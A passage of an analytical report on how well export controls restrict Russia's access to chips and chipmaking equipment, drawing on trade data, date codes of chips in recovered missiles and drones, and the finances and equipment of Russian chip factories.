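| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority goods from outside the coalition | Change in Russia's price against other buyers', to June 2024 | Up 122% |
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products | Change in price per kilogram against unsanctioned products, to December 2023 | No measurable rise |
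| Risinger and colleagues | Priority goods from China | Russia's price against that of China's other customers, 2025 | Premium of about 300% |
| Risinger and colleagues | Priority goods from all suppliers | Russia's price against the world price | Premium below 50% for most of the war |

### Chips alone

Figures that cover all priority goods are a poor guide to chips, which make up a minority of the trade and have their own suppliers and routes. The premium on Chinese sales is an especially poor guide because it is based on mainland China's exports, while most reported Tier 1 trade runs through Hong Kong. Among mainland sales, Tier 1 and Tier 2 goods also had the smallest premiums.

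Customs records give a fairly consistent picture of Russia's chip imports up to the end of 2023. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of semiconductors and related products had risen to about twice their 2021 value. Bilousova and colleagues counted $2.06 billion of semiconductors in the first ten months of 2023, or $206 million a month, very close to the level that Kossek and Stewart found for Tier 1 goods. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies didn't all draw on the same kind of records.

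In 2023, Russia probably got about as many chips as before the war and paid about twice as much for them. Kossek and Stewart found that the weight of Russia's Tier 1 imports was slightly below its pre-war trend even as the value rose. If the value doubled and the weight barely changed, the price per kilogram roughly doubled, which matches Miller's estimate.

Weight is a crude measure, though. A kilogram of server processors costs far more than a kilogram of simple controllers, so a shift towards expensive chips would also raise the average price per kilogram. And because arms factories wanted more chips than in 2021, some buyers could still have gone short even if the total supply held steady.

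Russia could bear the extra cost. If higher prices accounted for half of the $206 million a month, the controls added about $100 million a month to what Russia paid for chips, or roughly 0.5% of its total import bill.

The evidence has been much thinner since 2023. The mirror data put Tier 1 imports well below their pre-war level, but they also did in 2023, when customs records showed the opposite. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reached Russia in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

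There are signs that Russia has run short of at least memory and storage devices. *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia was considering whether to let importers bring in the two companies' products again without their consent, because its data centres lacked these devices. Export controls make memory chips, which are Tier 1 goods, harder for Russia to buy. But the chips were in short supply worldwide at the time, so Russia might have run short even without the controls.

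## What the chips in recovered weapons show

Good records of Russia's chip imports end at the close of 2023, but Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine since then still contain foreign chips. Many of these chips are marked with a date of manufacture, so the wreckage can show whether Russia still gets new chips and how quickly, though not reliably how many.

### Taking a weapon apart

Conflict Armament Research has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its investigators photograph the remains of a weapon, record the markings on each part and enter them in a database. Hayes reports that by September 2025 they had documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons used since the invasion.

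Ukrainian soldiers also examine recovered weapons. *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, describes the flight computer of a Geran-4 attack drone that came down in the Poltava region. The computer was an aluminium box smaller than a shoebox, with nine circuit boards inside. InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026) reports that an army specialist identified 105 parts and found no Russian ones. American companies had made 80 of the parts, including 61 from Texas Instruments or a firm it bought in 2011.

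Chip markings usually include the maker's name or logo and a model number. Many chips also carry a date code, typically four digits for the year and week, so 2607 means the seventh week of 2026. A chip dated after February 2022 cannot come from the stock Russia built up before the invasion.

To find out how a part reached Russia, investigators send its markings to the manufacturer and ask who bought it. Conflict Armament Research made more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. One concerned two parts from North Korean missiles that had hit Ukraine. A European company had made them and lawfully exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, and the reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One of the wholesalers had attended China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009.

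Many tracing requests fail because manufacturers make cheap parts by the million without individual serial numbers. Someone in the supply chain also tries to hide where the parts came from. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) describes a drone on which so many markings had been deliberately damaged that Ukrainian experts had to reconstruct some of them in a laboratory. Even a legible logo does not prove who made a chip, because the chip may be counterfeit.

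### From 450 types to 5,816 components

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and Byrne), the first detailed inventory of foreign components in Russian weapons. It was based on inspections of equipment that Ukraine had captured or shot down. The inspections found at least 450 types of foreign component in 27 weapons and other systems (RUSI, *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics*, 2022). About two-thirds came from American companies (HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022).

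A month later, Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) put the count at more than 650 component models from 144 foreign makers. Its investigators also found the same parts in very different weapons. The computers in a Kh-101 cruise missile and a Ka-52 helicopter, for example, had identical boards with identical foreign chips. Russia's dependence on such a narrow set of parts looked like an opportunity for the coalition.

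The newest parts in that study dated from 2021, so they showed that Russia depended on foreign chips but not that chips were getting past the 2022 controls. Most of the parts were probably legal to sell at the time, although RUSI found more than 80 components that were subject to US export controls, according to *Strengthening Sanctions to Stop Western Technology from Helping Russia’s Military Industrial Complex* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023). Bilousova and colleagues themselves counted 1,057 foreign components in 58 pieces of equipment.

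Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, keeps a public database that listed 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapons systems by August 2026, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). The Ukrainian Prosecutor General's Office lists more than 16,000 in a separate catalogue, YAC News reports. The two offices probably count differently. For instance, one may list each model once while the other lists every piece found. The totals have grown largely because investigators have examined more wrecks, so the growth does not show that Russia has become more dependent on foreign parts.

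The inventories show that the coalition has prioritized the right goods. Conflict Armament Research compared parts from a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, Shahed-type drones and a North Korean missile with the Common High Priority List. Less than 10% of the parts fell outside the list. Chips in the list's Tier 1 made up about 40% of the parts in the Kh-69 and more than a quarter of those in the drones.

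### The Kh-101 cruise missile

The Kh-101 missiles that Russian bombers launch at targets deep inside Ukraine each have a 13-digit production code that includes the quarter and year of manufacture. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes two that hit Kyiv on 23 November 2022. Russia had built one between July and September of that year and the other in October or November. The group documented seven more Kh-101s a year later. Russia had fired three of them within two months of production and another three within three months.

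The codes also number the missiles, which makes a rough estimate of output possible. FDD's Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia’s Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) gathered codes from 16 downed missiles. They implied that Russia had completed at least 20 batches between spring 2018 and November 2022 and started two more. One missile was the twentieth in its batch, so the analysis assumed at least 20 per batch:

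20 × 20 + 2 = 402 missiles in 1,698 days, or about 7 a month

Some analysts had thought Russia could make only three a month. The minimum for the second half of 2022 alone was about 11 a month, so production had probably risen after the controls began, although such a small sample could mislead. Ukrainian officials gave higher but inconsistent estimates. In November the defence minister said Russia had built 120 since the invasion, and in December a senior intelligence officer said 240.

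A new missile can contain old chips. Most of the datable parts found in Russian weapons in 2022 were made between 2014 and 2021, but a Kh-101 that Ukrainian experts examined after an attack on 20 January 2026 contained some parts from 2024 and 2025, according to Defence Matters (2026). Russia still fires these missiles soon after building them. Euromaidan Press' *We have guidance at home* (2026) reports that, according to President Zelenskyy, one that hit Kyiv in May 2026 was built in the second quarter of that year, which would make it at most two months old.

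Conflict Armament Research interpreted this haste as a likely sign of strained production and component supply. Russia evidently had few older Kh-101s that it was willing to fire. But the same haste would occur if the factories were doing well and the air force used every missile they delivered.

Counts of foreign parts in a single Kh-101 missile vary widely. Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues reported 53 parts from coalition and other democratic countries in one that hit Kryvyi Rih in June 2023. Ukraine's Security Service found 59 Western parts in the one that struck a Kyiv children's hospital in July 2024 but said that another could have up to 250, according to Ukrinform's *Russian Kh-101 missile may contain up to 250 parts of Western production*. Production series differ, and explosions destroy more of some missiles than of others, so a higher count from one wreck to the next is weak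 evidence of a trend.

### The Geran drones

The Shahed 136 is an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes on impact. Russia began using it in 2022 and now makes its own version, the Geran-2, mainly at a plant in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan. The newer Geran-4 has a jet engine, and the Geran-5 resembles a small cruise missile.

Shahed-type drones contain hardly any Russian electronics. Conflict Armament Research examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 drones that Ukraine recovered between 2022 and 2024, and could identify the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those were foreign. In Russian missiles, by contrast, about a third of the parts were Russian.

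The newest American chips come from a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down over the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. Yurchenko (2026) obtained HUR's report on the wreck for *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. The drone contained nearly 100 foreign components, and 12 had readable dates: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Several timing chips, which keep a circuit's operations in step, had markings consistent with those of the American company CTS and dates from January, February and March 2026. A diode attributed to Vishay, also American, was from mid-February. A microcontroller attributed to the European firm STMicroelectronics was from early February, and its markings pointed to final assembly in Malaysia.

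Chips from other drones have similar dates. Daly found that a Geran-2 that hit Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 had a chip from the American company Analog Devices that was about four months old. Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) gives two dates for a Geran-5.

| Drone | Shot down, recovered or used | Newest dated part | Longest the part can have taken | Source |
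|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed 136 | April 2023 | Chinese voltage converter, January 2023 | About 3 months | Hayes |
| Geran-5 | January 2026 | CTS timing chip, September 2025 | 3–5 months | Kyiv Independent |
| Geran-2 | March 2026 | Analog Devices chip, November 2025 | 4–5 months | Daly |
| Geran-4 | August 2026 | CTS timing chip, March 2026 | 4–5 months | Yurchenko |

Each interval includes every sale and shipment, the assembly of the circuit board and the drone, and any storage of the finished drone. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Zelenskyy's commissioner for sanctions policy, says that Western parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries, so those traders must work fast. The table overrepresents quick deliveries because it takes only the newest part from each drone, but ten of the 12 dated parts in the Geran-4 were less than 20 months old. Ordinary manufacturers also keep parts for weeks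 or months before using them, so the controls probably delay these chips by months at most.

The dates also suggest that Russia relies largely on current deliveries. If it had stockpiled several years' supply of these chips, its factories would probably be using older ones. A real interruption in deliveries could therefore reduce drone production within months, but nobody has managed to cause one.

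### More Chinese parts in old drones, more American parts in new ones

Russia has replaced many of the American parts in the Geran-2. *German parts make their way into Russian drones* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) cites a Ukrainian military intelligence representative who said that American components made up as much as 80% of some types of Shahed in 2023, but that up to 60% of components came from China by early 2026. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) puts the Chinese share of the foreign electronics at 65% by May 2026. Daly compared Geran-2s from February 2025 and March 2026 and found Chinese replacements for some simpler parts, but STMicroelectronics microcontrollers still ran the flight controls.

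The newer models do not continue the trend. The August 2026 Geran-4 had 76 American components out of 98 and only 10 Chinese ones, according to Shumlianskyi. A Geran-5 from September had 81 American components out of 115 and 11 Chinese ones. Redesign costs can explain why Russia keeps Western chips in an old weapon, but they explain less well why it uses them in a new one. The designers may have reused proven circuits, but they are unlikely to have chosen so many American parts if they had expected trouble buying them.

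Shumlianskyi adds that a Chinese manufacturer makes the flight computers for both jet drones specifically for Alabuga, with Western chips already on the boards. InternetUA instead takes the "AL" prefix on the boards' serial numbers as a sign that Alabuga made or finished them. Both could be true if a Chinese factory marks the boards to Alabuga's order. Where the boards are assembled affects the trade figures, because a Texas Instruments chip soldered to a board in Shenzhen would enter Russia as part of a computer, and nobody would count it among Russia's imports of Tier 1 goods.

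Dutch parts have become rare, at least in drones. Vlasiuk said that newer models had virtually none, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones*. In the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026), he credited cooperation with police and manufacturers for the disappearance of one Dutch company's parts from Shaheds. Shumlianskyi's lists for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 support this, since neither includes a Dutch component. But the Kh-101 from January 2026 reportedly had parts from Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, so the change does not extend to every weapon. Losing one brand also does Russia little harm unless the replacements are worse or more expensive.

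German transistors are still common. HUR's database listed 137 German components in March 2026, 58 of them from Infineon. The agency's representative told Oshuev and Berdnyk that Russian manufacturers were in no hurry to replace German parts with Chinese ones, which they considered inferior, because they had no trouble getting enough of the German ones.

### Russian parts in missiles

Missiles have moved further towards Russian electronics than drones have. Conflict Armament Research examined 466 datable components from a Kh-69 missile that Russia built in spring 2024. Almost half were Russian. The Russian share was 29% among parts made in 2021 and 90% among those made in 2023. This looks like rapid import substitution, but it may partly reflect timing. A part from a nearby factory reaches the assembly line sooner than one that has passed through several traders, and Russia may have been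 using up older foreign stock.

Russia gradually moved the Kalibr, a ship-launched cruise missile, to domestic electronics in 2023 and 2024, but a Kalibr from 2025 again had imported parts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia fitted Kalibr cruise missiles with cluster warheads*. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that 80–90% of the components on its guidance boards are foreign. The ministry suggests that the Russian parts made the missile less accurate, which would explain the return to imported ones, but it has published no accuracy figures.

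The strongest evidence for Russian self-sufficiency is the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?* (2026), by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, lists about 470 components from 25 Russian and Belarusian companies, found in the debris of attacks in November 2024 and January 2026. Most of the components dated from 2014 to 2018, so they are weak evidence of what Russian factories can make under the present controls. Russia had also used the missile only twice through January 2026, and a small stock of old parts that can supply a few missiles would not be enough for thousands of drones.

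A Russian label does not rule out foreign inputs either. The Oreshnik contains quartz resonators from the St Petersburg company Morion. Hayes notes that, according to trade records, Morion still buys foreign components through a company in China despite American and EU sanctions.

### How many parts Russia needs

HUR says that the control system of every Geran from the Geran-2 onwards uses between eight and 12 German transistors. In August 2025 a senior HUR officer said that Russia aimed to make 40,000 Geran-2s a year:

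40,000 × 8 = 320,000 transistors a year
40,000 × 12 = 480,000 transistors a year

Infineon makes about 30 billion chips a year, so even 480,000 transistors a year would be less than 0.002% of its output. If each weighed two grams, they would weigh just under a tonne, which one van could carry. Oshuev and Berdnyk found five on eBay for about $30. At that retail price, a year's supply would cost less than $3 million. The controls could therefore block most of Russia's trade in transistors and still leave enough for the drones.

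Estimates of the total number of foreign parts are much less reliable. The President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025) gives figures for one night's attack, on 5 October 2025.

| Weapons | Number | Foreign parts | Average per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | 496 | 100,688 | 203 |
| Kh-101 and Iskander-K cruise missiles | 42 | About 1,500 | 36 |
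| Kalibr cruise missiles | 9 | 405 | 45 |
| Kinzhal ballistic missiles | 2 | 192 | 96 |
| All | 549 | 102,785 | 187 |

Nobody could have recovered and dismantled all 549 weapons, so officials must have multiplied the number launched by a typical number of parts. The drone average is about twice the number of parts investigators have identified in a Geran-4 or Geran-5. Only about 250 of the drones were Shaheds, and if the others had few electronics, each Shahed would have to contain around 400 foreign parts to produce that average. That matches the maximum Ukraine's Security Service has given for one drone, so it is unlikely to be the average for a Shahed.

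Vlasiuk also told the Kyiv Independent that Russia received roughly 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025. At 187 per weapon, that would be enough for about 12,000 weapons. But the same article puts Geran production at nearly 3,000 a month, or up to 36,000 that year. Even at 100 foreign parts each, the Gerans alone would have needed about 3.6 million. The 2.2 million may cover only shipments that Ukraine has linked to arms makers, or count a finished circuit board as one component. It can hardly be all of Russia's chip imports, because at the 2023 level of spending each part would have cost more than $1,000.

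A third official figure is inconsistent with the other two. In July 2026 Vlasiuk said that the roughly 6,360 missiles and drones Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months contained 35,000 foreign components. That is an average of five or six per weapon, compared with 187 in the October figure. Perhaps the later figure includes only parts that experts examined. None of these totals is reliable enough to estimate Russia's supply. The date codes are better evidence, because other investigators can check a photograph of a marked chip.

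### What wreckage leaves out

Investigators see only weapons that Russia managed to build and fire. If a factory stops work because it lacks a chip, there is no wreckage to examine. Russia may therefore have had a serious shortage even if a downed missile contains every necessary part, and investigators need production figures to tell whether it did.

Some of the Western-branded parts are fake. Conflict Armament Research has confirmed counterfeits with manufacturers, and Bosch told Oshuev and Berdnyk that a fuel pump HUR had listed as a Bosch product was not one. Vlasiuk thinks that around 30% of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons could be counterfeits or unauthorised extra output from Asian factories. If he is right, better checks on distributors would not affect that share of the supply. CTS did not respond to questions about the March 2026 chips, so nobody has publicly confirmed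 that it made them.

Finding a part in a wreck does not prove that its maker sold it illegally. One German pump in a Geran-2 dated from July 2020, and its manufacturer had made it as a spare part for cars. Even a chip from 2026 may have been sold lawfully at first, and the wreck does not show how the chip then reached Russia. HUR assumes that Russia buys most of its German transistors in Germany through front companies, whereas customs records for Western chips in general point mainly to traders in China and Hong Kong.

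Most of the figures since 2025 come from the Ukrainian government, which wants tighter sanctions, or from journalists using its documents. Independent work by Conflict Armament Research supports the general picture up to early 2025, but no similar work has yet confirmed the 2026 date codes.

### Weapons output and quality

Russia's drone production has risen sharply. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Alabuga made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024, or nearly 600 a month. The Kyiv Independent put production at almost 3,000 a month in 2025, about five times as high. The first figure is a minimum for one plant, so the true growth may be smaller, but an increase on this scale is hard to reconcile with a severe chip shortage.

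Missile output has also grown, though by less than a widely repeated comparison suggests. Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages* relays an investigation that puts the increase at more than tenfold, from 56 missiles a year to about 50 a month. But the serial numbers imply that Russia was already making at least 86 a year between 2018 and 2022, so the increase would be sevenfold at most. The investigation also found component shortages, though these evidently did not stop the expansion.

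Russia has kept improving these weapons, although Emily Kilcrease expected in 2022 that the controls would freeze Russian technology at its existing level. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts four main upgrades to the Kh-101 missile since the invasion (Jennings, 2026, *Kyiv charts Kh-101 upgrades as Russia seeks to foil Ukrainian defences*). The missile now has decoys and a duplicated guidance system to resist jamming, Odessa Journal reports. The Geran-4 drone flies at around 500 kilometres an hour, compared with about 180 for earlier propeller-driven models, and can reach about eight kilometres in altitude, according to UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia’s Geran-4 Drone*. China helped by supplying the jet engine or its parts.

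Scarcer components have caused Russia more trouble. Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a lack of specific high-tech parts had become a major constraint and that replacements were not always as good. A more recent example is machine vision, which lets a drone recognise its target. Russia began actively adding it to drones, including some Shaheds, around spring 2025, but it did not become widespread. In Kyiv Post's *Russian Missiles Used in Deadly Kyiv Strike Contained Newly Made Western Components* (2026), Vlasiuk says this was probably because American agencies had blocked some critical supplies. Ukraine had documented more than ten disrupted supply channels in a year, some of them for Nvidia products. Vlasiuk cites photographs of seized shipments, which are good evidence that the seizures happened but don't show that they kept machine vision from spreading. His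 explanation is still plausible because few companies make machine-vision modules, so seized ones are much harder to replace than transistors.

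## Russian chip factories without Western foundries and equipment

Russia can buy finished chips from thousands of traders, but only a few companies sell the machines that make them. The coalition therefore had a better chance of stopping Russia from making chips than from buying them.

### Why chipmaking is easier to deny

Chipmaking equipment is harder to smuggle than chips. A trader can post a thousand microcontrollers in one parcel, but a lithography machine weighs several tonnes. The manufacturer's engineers normally install and align it, so the manufacturer knows which factory has it. A chip factory also needs dozens of other kinds of machine to coat, etch, heat and test the silicon, and a fault in one of them can stop production.

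The factory constantly uses up spare parts, very pure gases and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the chip's pattern is printed. Photoresist usually spoils within about a year, whereas an arms maker can store microcontrollers for years. Miller calls Russia's reliance on Western spare parts and materials a choke point and wants the allies, especially in Europe and Asia, to enforce the controls on these supplies more tightly. Russia was evidently still getting some of them in 2024.

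### The loss of TSMC

TSMC made the most advanced Russian-designed chips before the war. Baikal Electronics used TSMC's 28-nanometre process for the Baikal-M processor, and MCST used TSMC's 16-nanometre process for the Elbrus-16C. TSMC stopped serving Russian customers after the February 2022 controls, and Miller found two years later that Russian designers had lost most of their foreign foundries.

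No Russian factory could take over the work. If the area of a circuit grows with the square of the node's name, a 28-nanometre design made at 90 nanometres needs about ten times as much silicon:

(90 ÷ 28)² ≈ 10.3

This is only a rough guide, but such a large chip would use far more power and be much more likely to contain a flaw, so the designers would have to settle for a simpler, slower processor. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that Russian factories could make microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial processors, but nothing to replace Intel's and AMD's server processors.

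Chinese foundries had suitable processes, but US officials specifically threatened to punish the largest, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), for any trade with Russia, according to *Russia's Semiconductor Catastrophe*. Miller thought some Chinese foundries might be making Russian designs in secret but found no evidence of it. This lack of evidence only weakly suggests that they refused, since both sides would hide such a contract. Still, SMIC has good reason to avoid Russian orders, because its factories use a lot of American equipment and it cannot simply reopen under another name as a Hong Kong trader can.

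The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), a chip technology company near Moscow, planned to open a line in February 2026 that could package up to 100,000 chips a month. Packaging puts the bare silicon into a case with electrical contacts. www1.ru (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that ZNTC had already run test batches with chips from MCST and other Russian designers. The line can handle wafers 300 millimetres across and packages with up to 8,000 contacts. Mikron uses smaller wafers and cannot make processors that complex, so ZNTC probably expects at least some silicon from abroad. The test wafers could have been old TSMC stock or new work from an undisclosed foundry.

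### Mikron, Angstrem and their old machines

Mikron and Angstrem have their factories in Zelenograd. Tsybulska writes in an opinion article, *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, that the most advanced process Mikron uses for volume production is 90 nanometres, which TSMC reached in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* puts both companies' production between 250 and 90 nanometres.

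Angstrem supplies the Defence Ministry, state corporations and arms makers. Miller found that Russian chip factories have kept running since 2022.

Russian chip factories use old American and European tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*, which summarises Miller's full study. Some of their lithography machines belong to ASML's PAS 5500 series, which dates from the 1990s and includes models that can work down to 90 nanometres. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) found parts for these machines in popular online shops and reported that Russian buyers import parts and reassemble them. The Dutch newspaper Trouw similarly found that Russian firms had bought parts for ASML machines through China, according to The Moscow Times.

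Many of the online sellers are based in Singapore and South Korea. South Korea has belonged to the coalition since 2022, so sales from there point to weak enforcement rather than a gap in the law. Ukrainska Pravda describes both countries as having no sanctions on Russia, which is wrong about South Korea.

The age of Russia's chip factories partly protects them from export controls. Chip companies around the world have retired similar machines, and dealers break them up for parts, so controls on spare parts have some of the same weaknesses as controls on ordinary chips. Buying used parts is a practical way to keep a machine running, but a poor way to equip a new factory with hundreds of machines.

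### Output from 2024 to 2026

Miller reported in 2024 that Russian chipmakers were trying to raise output, but found little evidence of success. Miller thought limited access to Western tools and materials was the likely reason. More recent financial results also show no sign of growth.

Mikron's parent company, Element, had revenue of 15.78 billion roubles in the first half of 2026, 2% less than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Главный чиповый холдинг России получил выручку 15,78 миллиарда* (2026). Revenue from electronic components fell, while sales of electronic modules rose by 43% and sales of precision machinery by 28%. Element's material costs also rose substantially.

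Angstrem's revenue fell by almost a fifth in 2025, from about 5 billion roubles to 4.1 billion. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and reports a 2024 loss of 236.3 billion roubles, 47 times that year's revenue, which implies the 2024 figure.

Falling revenue makes a large increase in output unlikely, because prices in Russia were generally rising. The factory could still have made more chips while earning less if it cut its prices or switched to cheaper products.

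The companies' debts have much less to do with the 2022 controls. In 2008 Angstrem guaranteed an €815 million loan for a planned 110–130 nanometre chip factory. The project failed, and Angstrem still had 236.3 billion roubles of liabilities from it. In February 2026 the authorities approved an 18-month rescue plan that includes closing unprofitable production lines. Even the modest net loss of 2025 came mostly from obligations tied to a failed bank.

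Mikron is also short of money. CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reports that it has pledged buildings and equipment as security for loans of 11.6 billion roubles. Most of this replaced older loans, and only one credit line of 243 million roubles (about 2% of the total) was for an investment project. Mikron made a loss in 2025 and paid no dividend. A company that cannot get new machines would have little reason to borrow for expansion, but high interest rates would also discourage borrowing, and Element blames them along with inflation and sanctions.

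### Building the machines in Russia

According to russianelectronics.ru, the Russian government gave ZNTC, the only bidder, 5.7 billion roubles to develop domestic chipmaking equipment for 130 to 65 nanometres by 2026. That is about $78 million at the exchange rate of May 2026, a small sum for a programme that has to replace decades of foreign engineering.

ZNTC's first result was a 350-nanometre lithography machine, developed with the Belarusian company Planar and completed in spring 2025. It can print an area of 22 by 22 millimetres at a time, compared with 3.2 by 3.2 for earlier Russian machines, according to www1.ru's *With a resolution of 350 nm* (2025). It costs 561 million roubles, or about $7.6 million, with extended service and a five-year warranty. It processes 200-millimetre wafers at a rate of 43 an hour, while ASML's 130-nanometre machines process up to 180, according to www1.ru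 (2026).

In March 2025 Moscow's mayor said that the 350-nanometer lithography machine already had a confirmed customer, according to Technopolis Moscow's *The first Russian photolithograph with a resolution of 350 nanometers*. www1.ru (2025) reported a delivery contract that September, and ZNTC was selling the machine by April 2026, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026).

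| Project | Earlier target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine | Production in 2024 | On sale by April 2026 |
| 130 nm lithography machine | Production in 2026 | Production planned from 2027 |
| Karat analogue chip plant, Yekaterinburg | Opening by the end of 2026 | Opening planned for the end of 2027 |

The targets for the two machines came from Vasily Shpak, a deputy industry minister, according to laser.nsc.ru. A delay of one or two years is unremarkable for a first machine of this kind. But 350 nanometres is coarser than the processes that Mikron and Angstrem already run, so the machine would not make either factory more advanced. It could still print less demanding layers or make power electronics, and www1.ru named Mikron as a possible customer.

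The next step is harder than the numbers suggest. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture of its lens. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines. The 350-nanometre machine uses 365-nanometre light. Even with an aperture of 0.65, which is high for this kind of light, printing 130-nanometre features would require a k of 0.23, below the minimum. With 248-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.7, the required k is 0.37, which is demanding but possible. ZNTC therefore needs a different light source, lens and photoresist. It has started work on equipment for handling the photoresist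 and on an electron-beam machine with a resolution of 150 nanometres.

Russian weapons would still need foreign chips even if Russia had a working 130-nanometre machine. According to heise online's *Chip production*, the machine should be usable in 2027 or 2028, and investigators found Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nanometres or finer in Russian cruise missiles. Russian engineers could redesign some circuits around simpler parts, but those circuits would perform worse.

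Other plans are much longer-term. The Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microstructure Physics has a roadmap for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology used to make the most advanced chips. It runs from 40 nanometres in 2026 to below 10 by 2037, according to 3DTested's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. The institute chose a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres instead of ASML's 13.5, so it will need its own mirrors and light sources. In Novosibirsk, researchers are considering an X-ray lithography machine called Orel-7. The programme of a February 2026 seminar, ИФП СО РАН's *I Конференция-семинар «Физические проблемы технологии рентгеновской литографии»* (2026), lists the talk about it as a "design vision".

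The government has also announced a United Microelectronic Company with a budget of 1 trillion roubles and a fee on importers and manufacturers from September 2026, according to www1.ru's *Has Russia Lost in Microelectronics?* (2026). The budget is about $13.6 billion, more than nine times Element's total assets. But in August 2026 Element borrowed 8.6 billion roubles from a company linked to Sberbank, and sources told CNews that Element was short of money for a power-electronics plant (*Главный микроэлектронный холдинг России занял 8,6 млрд у структуры Сбербанка*, 2026).

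Karat is meant to supply all of Russia's analogue microwave chips, but Russia now makes only 10% of them. The head of the regional development corporation said the plant was delayed because a partner, the Detal design bureau, was not ready, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Launch of Yekaterinburg Microchip Plant to 2027* (2026). He did not blame missing foreign equipment, though a Russian official might be reluctant to do so.

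Epifanova (2023), in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia*, concluded that Russia had scaled back its technological goals and become more dependent on third countries. This conclusion still describes the chip industry more accurately than the government's targets do.

### Chipmaking equipment and machine tools compared

Trade data offer a rough test of whether the equipment controls held. In the tracker by Risinger and colleagues, machine tools were the only tier of priority goods whose imports rose, so imports fell in Tier 4.A, which contains the three customs codes for chipmaking machines.

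Tier 4.A also includes circuit boards and test instruments, so imports in the tier could fall even if imports of chipmaking machines did not. The figures are mirror data, and a few expensive machines can distort a month's total. Risinger and colleagues excluded one chipmaking code from a price comparison because its prices were extreme. Some chipmaking tools also got past the controls, since Miller's customs records include some from South Korea and Taiwan. But the decline in the tier and the lack of growth at Russian chip factories both suggest that imports of chipmaking machines fell.

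Machine tools were easier to replace than chipmaking equipment because China makes large numbers of them and each can work for years without its maker's help. Chinese companies also make chipmaking equipment, including tools for older nodes, but a chip factory needs many different machines that work together, and replacing one often means adjusting the steps before and after it.

The coalition thus probably restricted chipmaking equipment more effectively than machine tools, which matter more to this war. Russia can use imported chips in its missiles, so it doesn't need a bigger chip industry to build more of them. It does need machine tools to make engines and airframes, and it got more of those, though at a very high price. Holding back Mikron matters more in the long run, because it keeps Russia dependent on foreign chips that the coalition can still try to block.

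### Ukrainian strikes on chip plants

Since 2022, Ukraine has attacked some of the factories that the controls were meant to weaken. Its main target has been Kremniy El in Bryansk, near the Ukrainian border. According to Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk*, the plant had about 1,800 employees in 2025 and a catalogue of 1,200 components, and its director called it Russia's second-largest microelectronics producer. Its customers included the makers of Iskander and Kalibr missiles and of air defence systems, Tsybulska writes. The plant made most of its products at 500 nanometres, a process from the 1990s that is good enough for many power and analogue chips.

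Six drones hit the plant on the night of 24 January 2025. The plant stopped work and told the state news agency TASS that the drones had damaged production buildings and a warehouse of finished goods, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025).

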